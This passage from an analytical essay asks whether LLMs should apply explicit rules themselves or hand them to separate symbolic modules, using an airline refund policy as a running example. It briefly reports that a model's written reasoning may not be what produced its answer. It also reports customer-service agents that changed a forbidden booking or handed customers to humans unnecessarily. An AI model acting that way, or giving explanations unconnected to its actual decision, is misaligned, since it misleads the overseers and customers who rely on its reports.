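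These were small models that had never been trained on ordinary language, and a test on a larger one gave a more mixed result. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an LLM with eight billion weights, on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A* steps written in structured English. When trained on correct traces, it solved every new maze of that kind and all its traces were valid. On mazes with long corridors it scored 99.3%, compared with 78.2% for a version trained on answers alone and 76.6% for one trained on swapped traces. The researchers regard these results as largely consistent with their main ones. But only the correct traces improved on training with answers alone, so the content of a trace can matter in a model already trained on ordinary language.

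Even then, the procedure did not carry over to unfamiliar problems. In caves, the version with correct traces found a path 53.4% of the time, and only a third of those paths had valid traces. The version trained on answers alone did better, at 61.5%.

Training can therefore make an LLM's traces reliable on the kinds of cases it has practised. The airline's LLM might produce reliable logs for ordinary cancellations but not for unusual ones, and the logs would look the same for both. The airline could run a validator on every log, but the validator would have to contain R1 to R3 and apply them to the facts, so it would itself be a refund engine. Even a valid log would prove only that the policy supports refusing Ana, because the swapped traces show that a network can write out what looks like a symbolic procedure while getting its answer some other way.

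### A computer compiled into a transformer

A compiler avoids this uncertainty because it starts from the procedure and works out the weights. The idea predates the reasoning abilities of today's LLMs. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues showed how to set a transformer's weights so that it emulates a simple computer when its output is fed back in a loop. In March 2026, Percepta, a company that builds AI systems for large institutions, announced a more practical version. Its *Field Notes* (2026) describes a computer inside a transformer that can run arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

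*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains the design. The weights of Percepta's transformer act as an interpreter, a program that reads instructions one at a time and carries them out. The program to be run is given as tokens in the input. It is in WebAssembly, a low-level language with very simple instructions, and compilers can translate C and many other languages into it. To add 3 and 5, the program has instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. The transformer then emits tokens for 3, for 5, for the sum 8 and for the output, so every step of the run appears in the text.

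A computer has a memory that it can overwrite, but a transformer can only add tokens to the end of a text. To find out what is in memory slot *i*, it therefore has to look back to the token that last wrote to that slot. It does this with attention, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one and here takes the value with the highest score. If slot *j* has the key (2j, −j²) and the query for slot *i* is (i, 1), the score is:

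(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The last term is zero when j = i and lowers the score for every other slot, so the transformer retrieves exactly the right slot.

Each key is a pair of numbers, so the keys are points on a plane, and a geometric method can find the best one without comparing them all. The work for each lookup then grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. After a million tokens, a lookup takes roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million.

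Tzamos reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, with at most five tokens for each instruction. A Sudoku solver running inside the transformer finished a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens a second, a million tokens take more than half a minute, though the post also mentions millions of steps "in seconds". The same processor could run a million simple instructions directly in about a thousandth of a second. The design's benefit is that the transformer executes the program exactly, so a correct Sudoku program will run correctly inside it.

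### Missing details and reproductions

The post came without code or weights. It was also unclear about whether the prototype's interpreter was learned, because it described it that way but then mentioned machinery for generating the weights. Percepta had put the compiler on GitHub by March 25, and the description there makes clear that it compiles programs directly into transformer weights.

The post also doesn't show a model that can both hold a conversation and run programs. Its network has seven layers and represents each token with 36 numbers, far too few for a capable LLM. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, classifies the network as a dedicated machine for running programs.

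The most informative reproduction comes from @austegard.com. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a blog post by an AI system, describes how the system built its own version in a day and a half, under the direction of a software architect and using only Percepta's post. This version has 12 instructions and 964 compiled numbers, and its output matched an ordinary interpreter's, token for token, on every test program, including one that computes Fibonacci numbers. It is tiny compared with WebAssembly, and the test programs were few, but it confirms that the method works. A separate project, *mlx-transformer-vm*, is converting Percepta's code to other software. It has reproduced the interpreter's logic but not yet the step that builds the weights.

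The AI system first spent several stages trying to train a transformer to run programs. The trained transformer produced a perfect trace for 39 of 50 programs. It could fetch the two numbers it needed but couldn't reliably add them. @austegard.com reports that everything worked immediately when the system compiled the weights instead of training them.

Suitable weights can therefore exist even if training doesn't find them. *ALTA* (2025) presents a programming language and compiler for studying which procedures transformers can carry out at all. It extends RASP and Tracr, for example by allowing loops. One ALTA program adds numbers of any length. The compiler turns this program into weights, which proves that a transformer can do such addition without writing out intermediate steps.

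### How the weights were made

LoGiPT and Percepta's transformer both print their steps and work without an outside solver, so their outputs might look alike. Percepta's weights can be traced to a source program and a compiler, but nobody has a specification of what LoGiPT learned. Nobody has one for the symbolic mechanisms that arise in LLMs on their own either, so researchers have to find those mechanisms before anyone can rely on them.

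If the airline wrote R1 to R3 as a WebAssembly program and ran it inside Percepta's transformer, anyone who could read the program would know the policy it applies. In Ana's case, the trace would show the comparison of 10 with 14, and that line would be part of the computation because the next steps depend on it. A programmer could change the limit to 7 and work out the same seven affected combinations as before. She could also give Ana a true reason for the refusal. The procedure would have all four of the properties Sun wants, even though it would run entirely inside a neural network.

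His conclusion that symbolic processes should not be "forced" into LLMs seems to cover compiling too, but his reasons apply only to procedures that nobody can read. Whether anyone can read a procedure depends much more on how its weights were made than on where it runs. For example, the airline would understand three rules compiled into the weights better than an engine outside them that holds 200,000 uncommented rules from an LLM.

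Even when a compiled procedure is known exactly, a particular run can still go wrong. Sah compiled arithmetic into two ordinary LLMs, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, Qwen made no mistakes and Granite scored 99.17%, or about ten errors. Errors occur because these models store numbers with few digits of precision, and the rounding can make a carry wrong. When the compiled part used more precise numbers, both models scored 100%. Creel's distinction between knowing an algorithm and knowing what happened in a particular run therefore also applies to procedures compiled into the weights.

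Compiling still did far better than training. The same two models, fine-tuned on 12,800 examples of arithmetic, scored 42.2% and 61.7%. The fine-tuned models never continued a sentence after doing a sum in the middle of it, while the compiled versions did so at least 98% of the time.

Sah kept the arithmetic separate from the language. An LLM represents each token as a long list of numbers, and he lengthened this list to give the compiled circuit its own entries, which the model's original weights don't mix with the ones it uses for language. Versions that squeezed the circuit into the existing entries, or left out one of its components, either failed at arithmetic or did worse on language tests. In 11,134 checks on other text, the circuit never switched on by mistake. Similar work includes Qwenputer, Divyansh Agrawal's project to compile a computer into a pretrained LLM, and *LM2 Compiling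 a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), which builds on it.

All of this concerns arithmetic and programs, where the input is already symbolic. If the airline compiled its refund rules into an LLM, the LLM would still need learned weights to determine from an email whether Ana's note was a medical certificate.

### Training the model again

Developers usually fine-tune an LLM for new tasks and correct its behaviour, and these changes would affect the compiled weights too. Tzamos imagines people compiling new abilities into AI systems one at a time, without retraining the rest. @austegard.com sees an advantage in being able to train the whole system end to end, including the compiled part. But the compiler's guarantee holds only for the exact weights it wrote, and ordinary training changes all the weights slightly.

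Very small changes could be enough to break a compiled program. Suppose further training multiplies the first number in the memory query by 1 + ε, where ε is tiny. The score for slot *j* becomes:

2i(1 + ε)j − j²

This is highest when j = i(1 + ε), so the transformer retrieves the wrong slot when εi is more than one half in either direction. That takes an error in the query of half a per cent for slot 100, but only half a millionth for slot 1,000,000. A short program might therefore run perfectly after fine-tuning while a long one failed, and a developer who tested only short programs would miss the failure.

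Developers could instead freeze the compiled weights and train only the others. Comparing the frozen weights with the compiler's output would easily confirm that training hadn't changed them. The circuit would still perform the same computation, but the layers around it could change its inputs and how the model uses its output. If training rewarded only correct refund decisions, those layers might learn to decide cases by themselves and ignore the circuit, as some LLMs ignore the result of code they have just run.

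Nobody knows how likely this is for a design like Percepta's, because Tzamos reports no experiment in which a compiled transformer was trained further. The maze models give some reason to worry, since reinforcement learning made one of them better at finding paths but worse at writing valid traces. But that model had only learned to imitate A*, so a frozen circuit might withstand further training better.

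The airline could protect itself by controlling the circuit's input and output. Ordinary software would pass in the three facts and copy the verdict into Ana's letter, so training elsewhere in the LLM could not affect the step between them. The rules would then run inside the network, but the airline would have restored the boundary it was trying to remove.

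## The objection that one network can hold both processes

Compiled circuits show that a neural network can run exact rules if somebody builds them in. The objection is that an ordinary LLM could hold both intuition and rule-following without that help. The brain is a precedent, since one mass of neurons recognises a friend's face and does long division. Sun himself grants that LLMs may one day do all symbolic processing. If they do, a separate symbolic system would only duplicate what the network already contains.

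The claim that one network can hold both processes could mean one of three things. It could be about behaviour, meaning that the same weights sometimes produce quick, intuitive answers and sometimes careful, rule-like ones. It could be about mechanisms, meaning that parts of the network represent variables and apply rules to them. Or it could mean that intuition and deliberation were never different kinds of process, so there is nothing to divide between two systems.

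A model could behave in two ways using a single mechanism, so its behavior alone would not show that it contains two. Finding a symbolic mechanism inside it would also not show that the mechanism determines the model's output in every case.

### A rule interpreter inside the network

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a detailed version of the idea in the 1980s. As a connectionist, he modelled the mind as a network of simple units. In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky (1987) considered a hybrid much like Sun's, with one formalism for conscious rules and another for intuition. He thought it might have considerable practical value, but it left him with theoretical puzzles about how the two parts would communicate, how rule-following would turn into intuition with practice, and why people make mistakes in logic.

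He proposed building the rule-follower from the same network as the intuition. Suppose someone teaches the network the refund policy in words, and it stores each rule as a pattern of activity. When a passenger has a medical certificate, the activity for "medical certificate" revives the rest of R2, including "refund the ticket". The network's language ability then interprets the rule as if an instructor had just spoken it. This creates a new situation, which may revive another rule. After enough practice, the network learns connections that lead straight from the case to the decision, so quickly that it decides before it can revive the rule.

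*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) concluded that a network's connections can hold both memorised rules and intuitive knowledge. The rules are quick to acquire, largely independent of context, and usable only one at a time. Intuitive knowledge takes long experience to build, depends heavily on context, and can satisfy thousands of constraints at once.

An LLM that reasons in writing works somewhat similarly. When it writes "R1 requires 14 days", the sentence becomes part of its input, and later tokens can depend on it. The rule is in the text rather than in a revived memory, but in both cases a language system follows an instruction it gave itself.

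Smolensky liked that such a network would choose its rules by intuition, retrieving the best match even when no rule matched well. This is attractive in a theory of the mind, but it would worry the airline. A physiotherapist's note resembles a medical certificate, so the network might retrieve R2 even though nobody had decided that the rule should apply to such notes.

He also explained that people write rules down so that many people can consult them, different people can check whether they have been applied correctly, and beginners can follow them. His examples were a nation's laws and an organisation's rules, and he described the goal as a decision system that exists outside any single person. This is close to Sun's argument from what people want, although Smolensky would have put the rule interpreter inside the network. His theory explains how a clerk could follow the refund policy using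 only neurons, but the airline would still want the policy on paper.

### Whether the network only implements a symbolic system

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique also published in 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thoughts have parts and structure, as sentences do. For example, anyone who can think that Ana paid the airline can also think that the airline paid Ana. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises their challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If a network only associates unstructured representations, it can't explain much of human thought. If it processes structured representations, it merely implements a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program, and adds nothing to psychology.

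Smolensky accepted that a symbolic program could closely describe conscious rule-following. He thought a symbolic description of intuition could only be approximate, just as classical mechanics only approximates quantum mechanics. A complete and exact account would have to describe the network's individual units.

The two sides were arguing about how to explain the mind, but the answer also matters to an auditor. If a network exactly implemented R1 to R3, anyone who knew those rules could explain and predict its every decision. If the rules only approximated what the network did, they would predict most decisions correctly but might get Ana's wrong. The airline should therefore hope for "mere" implementation. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument doesn't establish whether the airline's LLM implements the policy exactly, or provide a way to find out.

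### One model that answers in two ways

Much of the original case for two systems of reasoning came from *content effects*, in which people reason better when logic agrees with what they already believe. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models have them too.

One of their tasks used arguments like this: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. People often accept it. They are much less likely to accept that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form. All five models tested, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, judged validity more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one, as did the human volunteers.

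A second task was Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over to test the rule are D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose D and 3. The puzzle becomes easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Realistic rules like this one clearly helped three of the five models, and the advantage was marginal in the other two.

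A few worked examples also made one model much more logical on simpler problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Its answers went from strongly biased to nearly perfect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a single system can reproduce both the biased and the consistent reasoning that psychologists had attributed to two separate systems. They suggest that the model may have learned a control mechanism that chooses between an intuitive answer and a logical one, though they had not looked for it inside the models. Developers could then improve this mechanism instead of adding a second system. They also note that in people, such control seems to depend mainly on brain regions outside the language areas, which fits a divided design better than a single network.

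Sun takes the content effects in this work both as a sign that LLMs capture human intuition and as evidence that they don't follow rules rigorously. He adds that educated people can eliminate such effects, for example when they prove theorems. But Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract card puzzles. Mathematicians avoid such mistakes in proofs partly because they write the steps down and check them.

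Developers have since turned the two ways of answering into a setting. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could reply at once or reason at length first, and developers could limit how many tokens it used for reasoning. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released two months later, on both kinds of response and gave it a similar switch. Turning reasoning off places an empty reasoning section before the answer, so the model goes straight to its reply. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, instead used a router to send each query to either a fast model or a separate reasoning model, so it was not an example of one network doing both.

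By late 2026, leading models commonly offered several levels of effort, so the claim about behaviour is true. The same network can refuse Ana instantly, or write half a page about R1 and then refuse her.

This doesn't show that the network contains two kinds of process. The switch changes how much the model writes before it answers, but the same weights compute every token in much the same way. Someone who defines deliberation by time and effort will see two processes, but Sun's criteria are representation and precision, which the switch by itself doesn't change.

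### Symbolic mechanisms inside Llama

Evidence about mechanisms has to come from inside the network. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, as it solves a simple puzzle. Given "lamp river lamp", "stone glove stone" and then "cloud fork", for example, the model has to supply the next word. The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "cloud". With an ABB pattern, such as "lamp river river", the answer would be "fork". The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between them could not help. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

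They found three stages, each carried out by its own set of attention heads:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* detect that the last word of an example repeats the first, and represent it as an A, mostly regardless of which word it is.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the finished examples to predict that an A should come next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word is the A in the unfinished example, and produce "cloud".

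The final lookup resembles what an ordinary program does when it fetches the value of a variable.

To test whether these heads really cause the answer, Yang and colleagues copied activity from one prompt into another. In "lamp river lamp", the final "lamp" is an A. In "river lamp lamp", the same word in the same place is a B. They ran the model on the second prompt, recorded a head's output at the final "lamp", and inserted it while the model processed the first. Because the word is identical, a change in the answer from "cloud" to "fork" must come from the role that the head had recorded. They scored each head like this, where the words stand for the model's raw scores for those answers:

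effect = (fork − cloud, after the swap) − (fork − cloud, before the swap)

To find the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and exchanged the two words in the unfinished example.

They also disabled heads, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to cause the same drop. The model therefore needed the heads they had identified.

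This is strong evidence that one network can contain distinct symbolic mechanisms, at least for a puzzle with two rules. But the heads' output also carried some information about the particular words, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain content effects in LLMs. They think the model approximates the three stages, and that the human brain may do something similar.

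The approximation matters to the airline. If a mechanism like Llama's applied R1, traces of Ana's name or the wording of her email could leak into the slot for the number of days and occasionally affect the result.

### Same accuracy, different mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the puzzle with only one finished example. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama had, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating their internal representation of the two candidate words until the right one was in position to be the output. Two networks can therefore solve nearly the same puzzle with partly different mechanisms, so an auditor who understood one could not assume that the other worked the same way.

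The researchers then varied the training data. To measure how far a model relied on abstract roles, they worked out its average internal activity for an A and for a B at the last word of the example. They subtracted one average, added the other, and counted how often the answer changed to the one that the opposite rule would give:

flip rate = answers that switched to the opposite rule's ÷ all prompts tested

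One experiment varied how many words were restricted to a single role during training. When no words were restricted, the flip rate was 98%. When every word appeared only as an A or only as a B, the flip rate was near zero, because the models could learn which words went with which role and ignore the pattern. Yet accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind was nearly perfect in both cases.

When tested with the words' roles reversed, models that had trained on fully restricted words failed if their vocabulary had only 100 words. Models trained with much larger vocabularies passed at every level of restriction.

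The mechanism a model used also depended on how long it had been trained. Models with small vocabularies first learned a statistical shortcut that generalised to new puzzles, and developed the symbolic mechanism only long after their accuracy had levelled off. An airline that kept training its LLM could therefore change how the model decided refunds without seeing any change in its test scores.

A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% when its training data were varied enough, so the transformer design was not essential. Since LLMs learn from text far more varied than these puzzles, this result makes it more plausible that they develop many such mechanisms. Li and Webb caution that they don't know how their findings carry over to large models trained on mixed data.

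### Doubts that there are two kinds of process

Some psychologists would reject the question of whether one network can hold both processes. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and sometimes the same ones. For example, a fielder can run so that the ball stays at a constant angle in his view, either without knowing he does it or because a coach told him to. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that the features usually listed for intuitive thinking, such as being fast, unconscious, unintentional and effortless, don't reliably occur together. Driving a familiar route takes little effort, for instance, but people do it on purpose. De Neys has argued that existing evidence can't settle whether intuitive and deliberate thinking differ in kind or only in degree, and that psychologists can study how they interact without knowing the answer.

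Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a difference of degree, suggesting that abstract reasoning may be a graded ability that depends on content in both people and models. By contrast, Riedmiller (2025) argues in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* that neural networks are fundamentally System 1 and need to interact with a symbolic System 2 to behave intelligently. Her opening example is an AI assistant that adds 6 and 58 and gets 66. Mistakes like this are no longer good evidence about leading models, but the thesis also argues from computational complexity theory.

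Silver and Mitchell (2023) propose in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* that symbols are mainly tools for communicating with other people and with oneself, and that the thinking is done by the patterns of neural activity that symbols describe. Their evidence comes partly from brain scans, which show nearly the same activity for a concept such as a house whether someone reads the English word, reads the Portuguese word or sees a picture. In another kind of scan, researchers could tell the length of a written word from brain activity about a tenth of a second after it appeared. After three tenths of a second they no longer could, while the activity for the word's meaning was still building up. The brain seems to use the form of the word briefly to find the concept.

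These scans concern single words, so they show little about how people follow a rule with several conditions. But if Silver and Mitchell are right, a rule that someone states only describes her thinking, and like other descriptions it could be wrong, as Wason and Evans found. The airline's written policy would be useful because, as Silver and Mitchell argue, it lets people share knowledge and justify decisions to one another.

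If there is only one kind of process, Sun can no longer use psychology to decide where a system should be divided. His argument from what people want still holds, because it compares software that people can read with software that they can't. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer may be right that intuition follows rules, and the refund LLM may follow some too, but the official still can't look those rules up.

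### Sun's replies

In his 2024 paper, Sun writes that his two-part argument also counters the claim that one LLM could hold both processes. The argument concerns what people want from a system and what a mind needs.

The part about what people want is a reason not to rely on coexistence, but it can't show that coexistence is impossible. A company may forbid the same employee to approve and pay invoices, even though she could easily do both, because other people need to be able to check her. Likewise, Sun can reasonably say that the airline should keep R1 to R3 outside its LLM, however well the LLM could follow them. That advice doesn't contradict the claim that one network can hold both processes.

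Sun's argument about what a mind needs bears on whether one network can hold both processes, because he claims that LLMs lack abilities that explicit processes supply, such as true one-shot learning. But that claim weakens as LLMs improve, and Sun grants that they may eventually capture all symbolic processing, so he can't rule out coexistence.

In his other answer, the 2025 comparison with chess masters, Sun treats strong reasoning as well-trained intuition. He is right that performance alone doesn't reveal the process behind it, since Li and Webb's models scored equally well with different mechanisms. In another chess example, from Sun's 2024 paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that computers would never beat the best players because they lacked intuition, but Deep Blue later won by raw computing power.

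However, when LLMs are swayed by content or break the rules of logic, Sun counts this as evidence that they lack explicit processes, but when they reason well, he attributes it to well-trained intuition. He writes that implicit processes are enough to explain the limited symbolic abilities of LLMs, since human intuition has limited symbolic abilities too. On this view, no test score could count against his classification.

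Sun says that good performance *alone* is not enough, which leaves room for other evidence. Some of that evidence suggests that the comparison with a chess master is incomplete. A master sees the move before she analyses it, but reasoning models often need to write out steps before they can answer. Most of the models that Dhoot and colleagues tested had to write out multiplications of large numbers to get them right. A trained intuition that produced the whole answer at once would not need the steps. Sun could reply that each written step is a small intuition. That may well be true, but Smolensky's rule interpreter is also made of intuitive steps, and he used it to explain conscious rule-following.

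Sun defines explicit processes as using symbolic representations and precise processing, so a better test is to look for those inside the network. The mechanisms in Llama meet this standard only partly, because their variables are distributed and somewhat leaky. An interpreter compiled into a transformer comes much closer, since it executes a program's discrete steps exactly. A network with both learned weights and a compiled interpreter would therefore hold both of Sun's kinds of process. Whether ordinary training can produce anything as exact is still an open question, which experiments like those of Yang and colleagues could answer, unlike test scores.

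### What a single network would need

A network that holds both processes could still satisfy Sun if it had the four properties he wants. To show that the network is transparent, the airline would have to find a mechanism that applies R1, rule out any shortcut elsewhere in the network that could decide the case first, and repeat this work for each new model and after each round of training.

Trackability would require a record of which process had produced each decision. If Lampinen and colleagues are right that LLMs learn a control mechanism that chooses between intuitive and logical answers, it would be the most important thing to record. In Ana's case, the auditor would want to know whether the network had applied R3 or had reacted to the email's resemblance to other refused claims. Having the model reason at length would not settle this, since the written steps may not be what produced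 the answer.

To explain the refusal truthfully, the network would have to base its explanation on the same activity that caused the decision. Researchers could test this by changing that activity and checking whether the stated reason also changed. If they changed the network's internal record of the notice from 10 days to 20, the decision should change to a refund and the explanation should mention 20 days.

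Li and Webb's intervention has come closest so far to providing controllability. By exchanging the internal representations of A and B, they made their best models follow the opposite rule on every prompt. But those models had already learned both rules and did nothing except solve the puzzle. To lower its limit from 14 days to 7, the airline would need an equally reliable way to change one number inside a model that also reads emails and writes letters. It would also need a way to show that the change affected only the seven combinations it was meant to affect.

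## What separation costs

Sun also assumes that the benefits of a separate module outweigh its drawbacks, though he never tallies the drawbacks. For the airline, they could include wrong decisions that the LLM alone would have got right, requests that the rules don't cover, and the hours staff spend writing and updating the rules.

### When a solver improves accuracy

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares two ways of using the same LLM. In one, the model reasons in a chain of thought and then answers. In the other, it translates the problem into Prolog or Python, and a solver works out the answer. The table gives GPT-4o's scores, using the better of the two languages where He and Wang tried both.

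| Task | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| School arithmetic with a missing input | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Deductions from facts in ordinary language | 81.8% | 27.4% |

On ordinary school arithmetic, chain of thought scored 94.6% and beat every version with a solver.

The solver helped most with the puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each person eats, drinks or owns. A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* properties has (N!)^M possible arrangements, or about 10¹⁷ for six houses and six properties. A solver tries a value, works out the consequences, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. LLMs tended to deduce one fact after another instead of using trial and error, and on hard puzzles their deductions often didn't follow from the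 clues.

The deductions in ordinary language went badly for a different reason. The translations left out unstated assumptions, as they did with legal texts. However, GPT-4o wrote that Prolog without a worked example. On the puzzles, a single example raised its Python score from 38.1% to 71.7%, so 27.4% may understate what it could do.

A solver can also make up for a weak model. CodeLlama-13B solved 35.2% of the puzzles by writing Python, more than the much larger GPT-4o solved by chain of thought. If solvers mainly compensate for weakness, their advantage should shrink as models improve.

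### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the advantage has since shrunk or disappeared on some tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231.

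The totals don't show how much results varied between kinds of problem. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one group, where the planner solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in another, where the planner solved 31. The planner also ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas the LLMs needed clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Corrêa and colleagues counted an LLM's plan only if a separate program had verified it, so an LLM that no longer needs a symbolic program to find an answer may still need one to check it.

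How much a planner helps varies even among recent models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 with a planner scored 100% on three of four planning tests and over 90% on the fourth, much better than it did alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without one.

A solver can also make results worse. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on three kinds of scheduling problem and on logic puzzles. The models did worse when they wrote a program for a solver than when they answered directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, according to the paper's summary, though its detailed counts add up to 16. Most of the errors in meaning the researchers examined by hand came from wrongly stated constraints, such as a start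 time entered as an end time.

Such errors build up as problems grow. If a model translates each clue correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 20 clues in a puzzle right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). In most of the remaining cases, the solver answers the wrong puzzle. Separation improves accuracy only when the model translates problems more reliably than it solves them.

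LLMs still do better with a solver on very large searches. On ZebraLogic, the best score on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, from a version of OpenAI's o3-mini released in January 2025. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.9% for a solver paired with an open model of 24 billion weights. Today's leading LLMs would probably beat o3-mini, so the six-point gap may overstate the solver's current advantage. The researchers also made puzzles with up to eight houses and ten properties, which allow about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. With a solver, the open model gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of them. Without one, it reached its limit of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before answering.

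The benefit doesn't always carry over to other problems. On puzzles like those it had trained on, the model that Sun and Meel trained to call solvers beat Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 93.0%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 92.0%. On a broader collection of 1,901 puzzles, it scored 59.9%, while the two larger models scored 72.5% and 70.9%.

Separation can save computing, because reasoning models usually write less when they translate a problem for a solver than when they solve it themselves. But a model loses part of that saving if it does the solver's work anyway. Amonkar and colleagues later studied this habit and found that it took up 24% of the models' reasoning tokens.

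Applying the refund policy requires no search, and LLMs already apply short, clear rules well from a prompt, so a module probably wouldn't improve the airline's accuracy much on straightforward cases.

### Agents that misapply a policy

Winikoff (2026), in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, argues that agents controlled only by an LLM don't perform well enough. In a simple first scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) chose a rescue drone's next action from a ranked list of priorities. ChatGPT chose correctly in all six situations and Claude in five. Both made more mistakes when he changed the ranking. When he reversed it, exploring came first, so the drone should always have explored, but both models sent it to deliver food and water.

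He then examined records from τ²-bench, a test in which an LLM serves customers under a written policy. For its airline tasks, he read 50 runs by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, of which seven had failed. In three of the seven, the model had misapplied the policy:

- A customer wanted to cancel a booking made more than 24 hours earlier, which was too late. The model looked at the dates but not the times, and concluded that the booking was recent enough.
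- The model changed a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids.
- The model failed to cancel a business-class booking that the customer was entitled to cancel.

In two other runs, the model handed the customer to a human unnecessarily. In another, it apparently cancelled three flights instead of two. Winikoff suspects that in the seventh the model was right and the test's official answer was wrong.

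He proposes formalising the policy and having a separate module check each action before the LLM carries it out, or building simple checks into the agent's tools. The LLM would still hold the conversation. Such a check could have blocked the first two errors, since ordinary software can easily compare two times. But a check that runs only when the agent acts can't catch the third error, because the agent failed to act when it should have.

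Three errors by one model are weak evidence for a general claim about LLMs. The 50 runs were also not typical, since only 14% failed, while the model scored 71% overall on these tasks. Still, rare errors matter to a large organisation. If an airline handled 50,000 refund requests a year and an LLM misapplied the policy in one case in a hundred, 500 passengers a year would get the wrong decision. An engine would prevent those errors, but not the ones the LLM makes when it reads the emails.

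A module can check only the policy requirements it has the information for. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements. Checking 29 of them requires the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup, in addition to the details of the proposed action. A module with access to the airline's database could check some of these. But if a requirement depends on what the customer said, an LLM usually has to translate the customer's words into a form the module can use.

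### Who writes the rules

Cyc is the extreme example of knowledge written by hand. Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense, including the kind of unstated assumption that GPT-4o left out of its Prolog. His staff wrote statements in a formal language, hoping that Cyc would eventually have enough of them to learn the rest by reading. Lenat was still working on it when he died in 2023. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but Cyc never became able to learn on its own.

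Developers would face work on this scale if they tried to keep all symbolic knowledge outside the LLM, as the strict reading of Sun's conclusion requires. The weaker reading requires far less. The airline has to write a refund policy anyway, and its LLM can already handle concepts such as doctors and departure dates, so developers only have to put R1 to R3 into the engine. The work increases again if the rules multiply, as XCON's maintainers found.

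LLMs can now do much of the work of drafting rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the τ²-bench airline policy into 16 rules in one attempt, and the rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues had a model draft rules for three customer-service policies, then corrected the drafts by hand. The result was 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

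Drafting is much less reliable when the model has to specify how a whole system behaves. Engineers use the formal language TLA+ to describe, for example, how several computers share data without corrupting it. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), three leading models wrote 300 specifications, of which 10.0% were correct. Supplying the names that the checking program expected raised this to 18.7%. When the specifications also had to guarantee a property that was not trivially true, only 1.7% of the original 300 passed. The models wrote valid syntax far more often than correct specifications, so a draft that runs without errors may still be wrong.

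LLMs therefore reduce the work of writing rules more than the work of checking them. Somebody who knows the refund policy still has to read the draft and think of awkward cases to test, such as a passenger who cancels exactly 14 days ahead. That might take an afternoon for three rules, but with thousands, staff may approve rules they haven't read carefully or understood, and the airline would get little benefit from paying for a readable policy.

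### The bitter lesson

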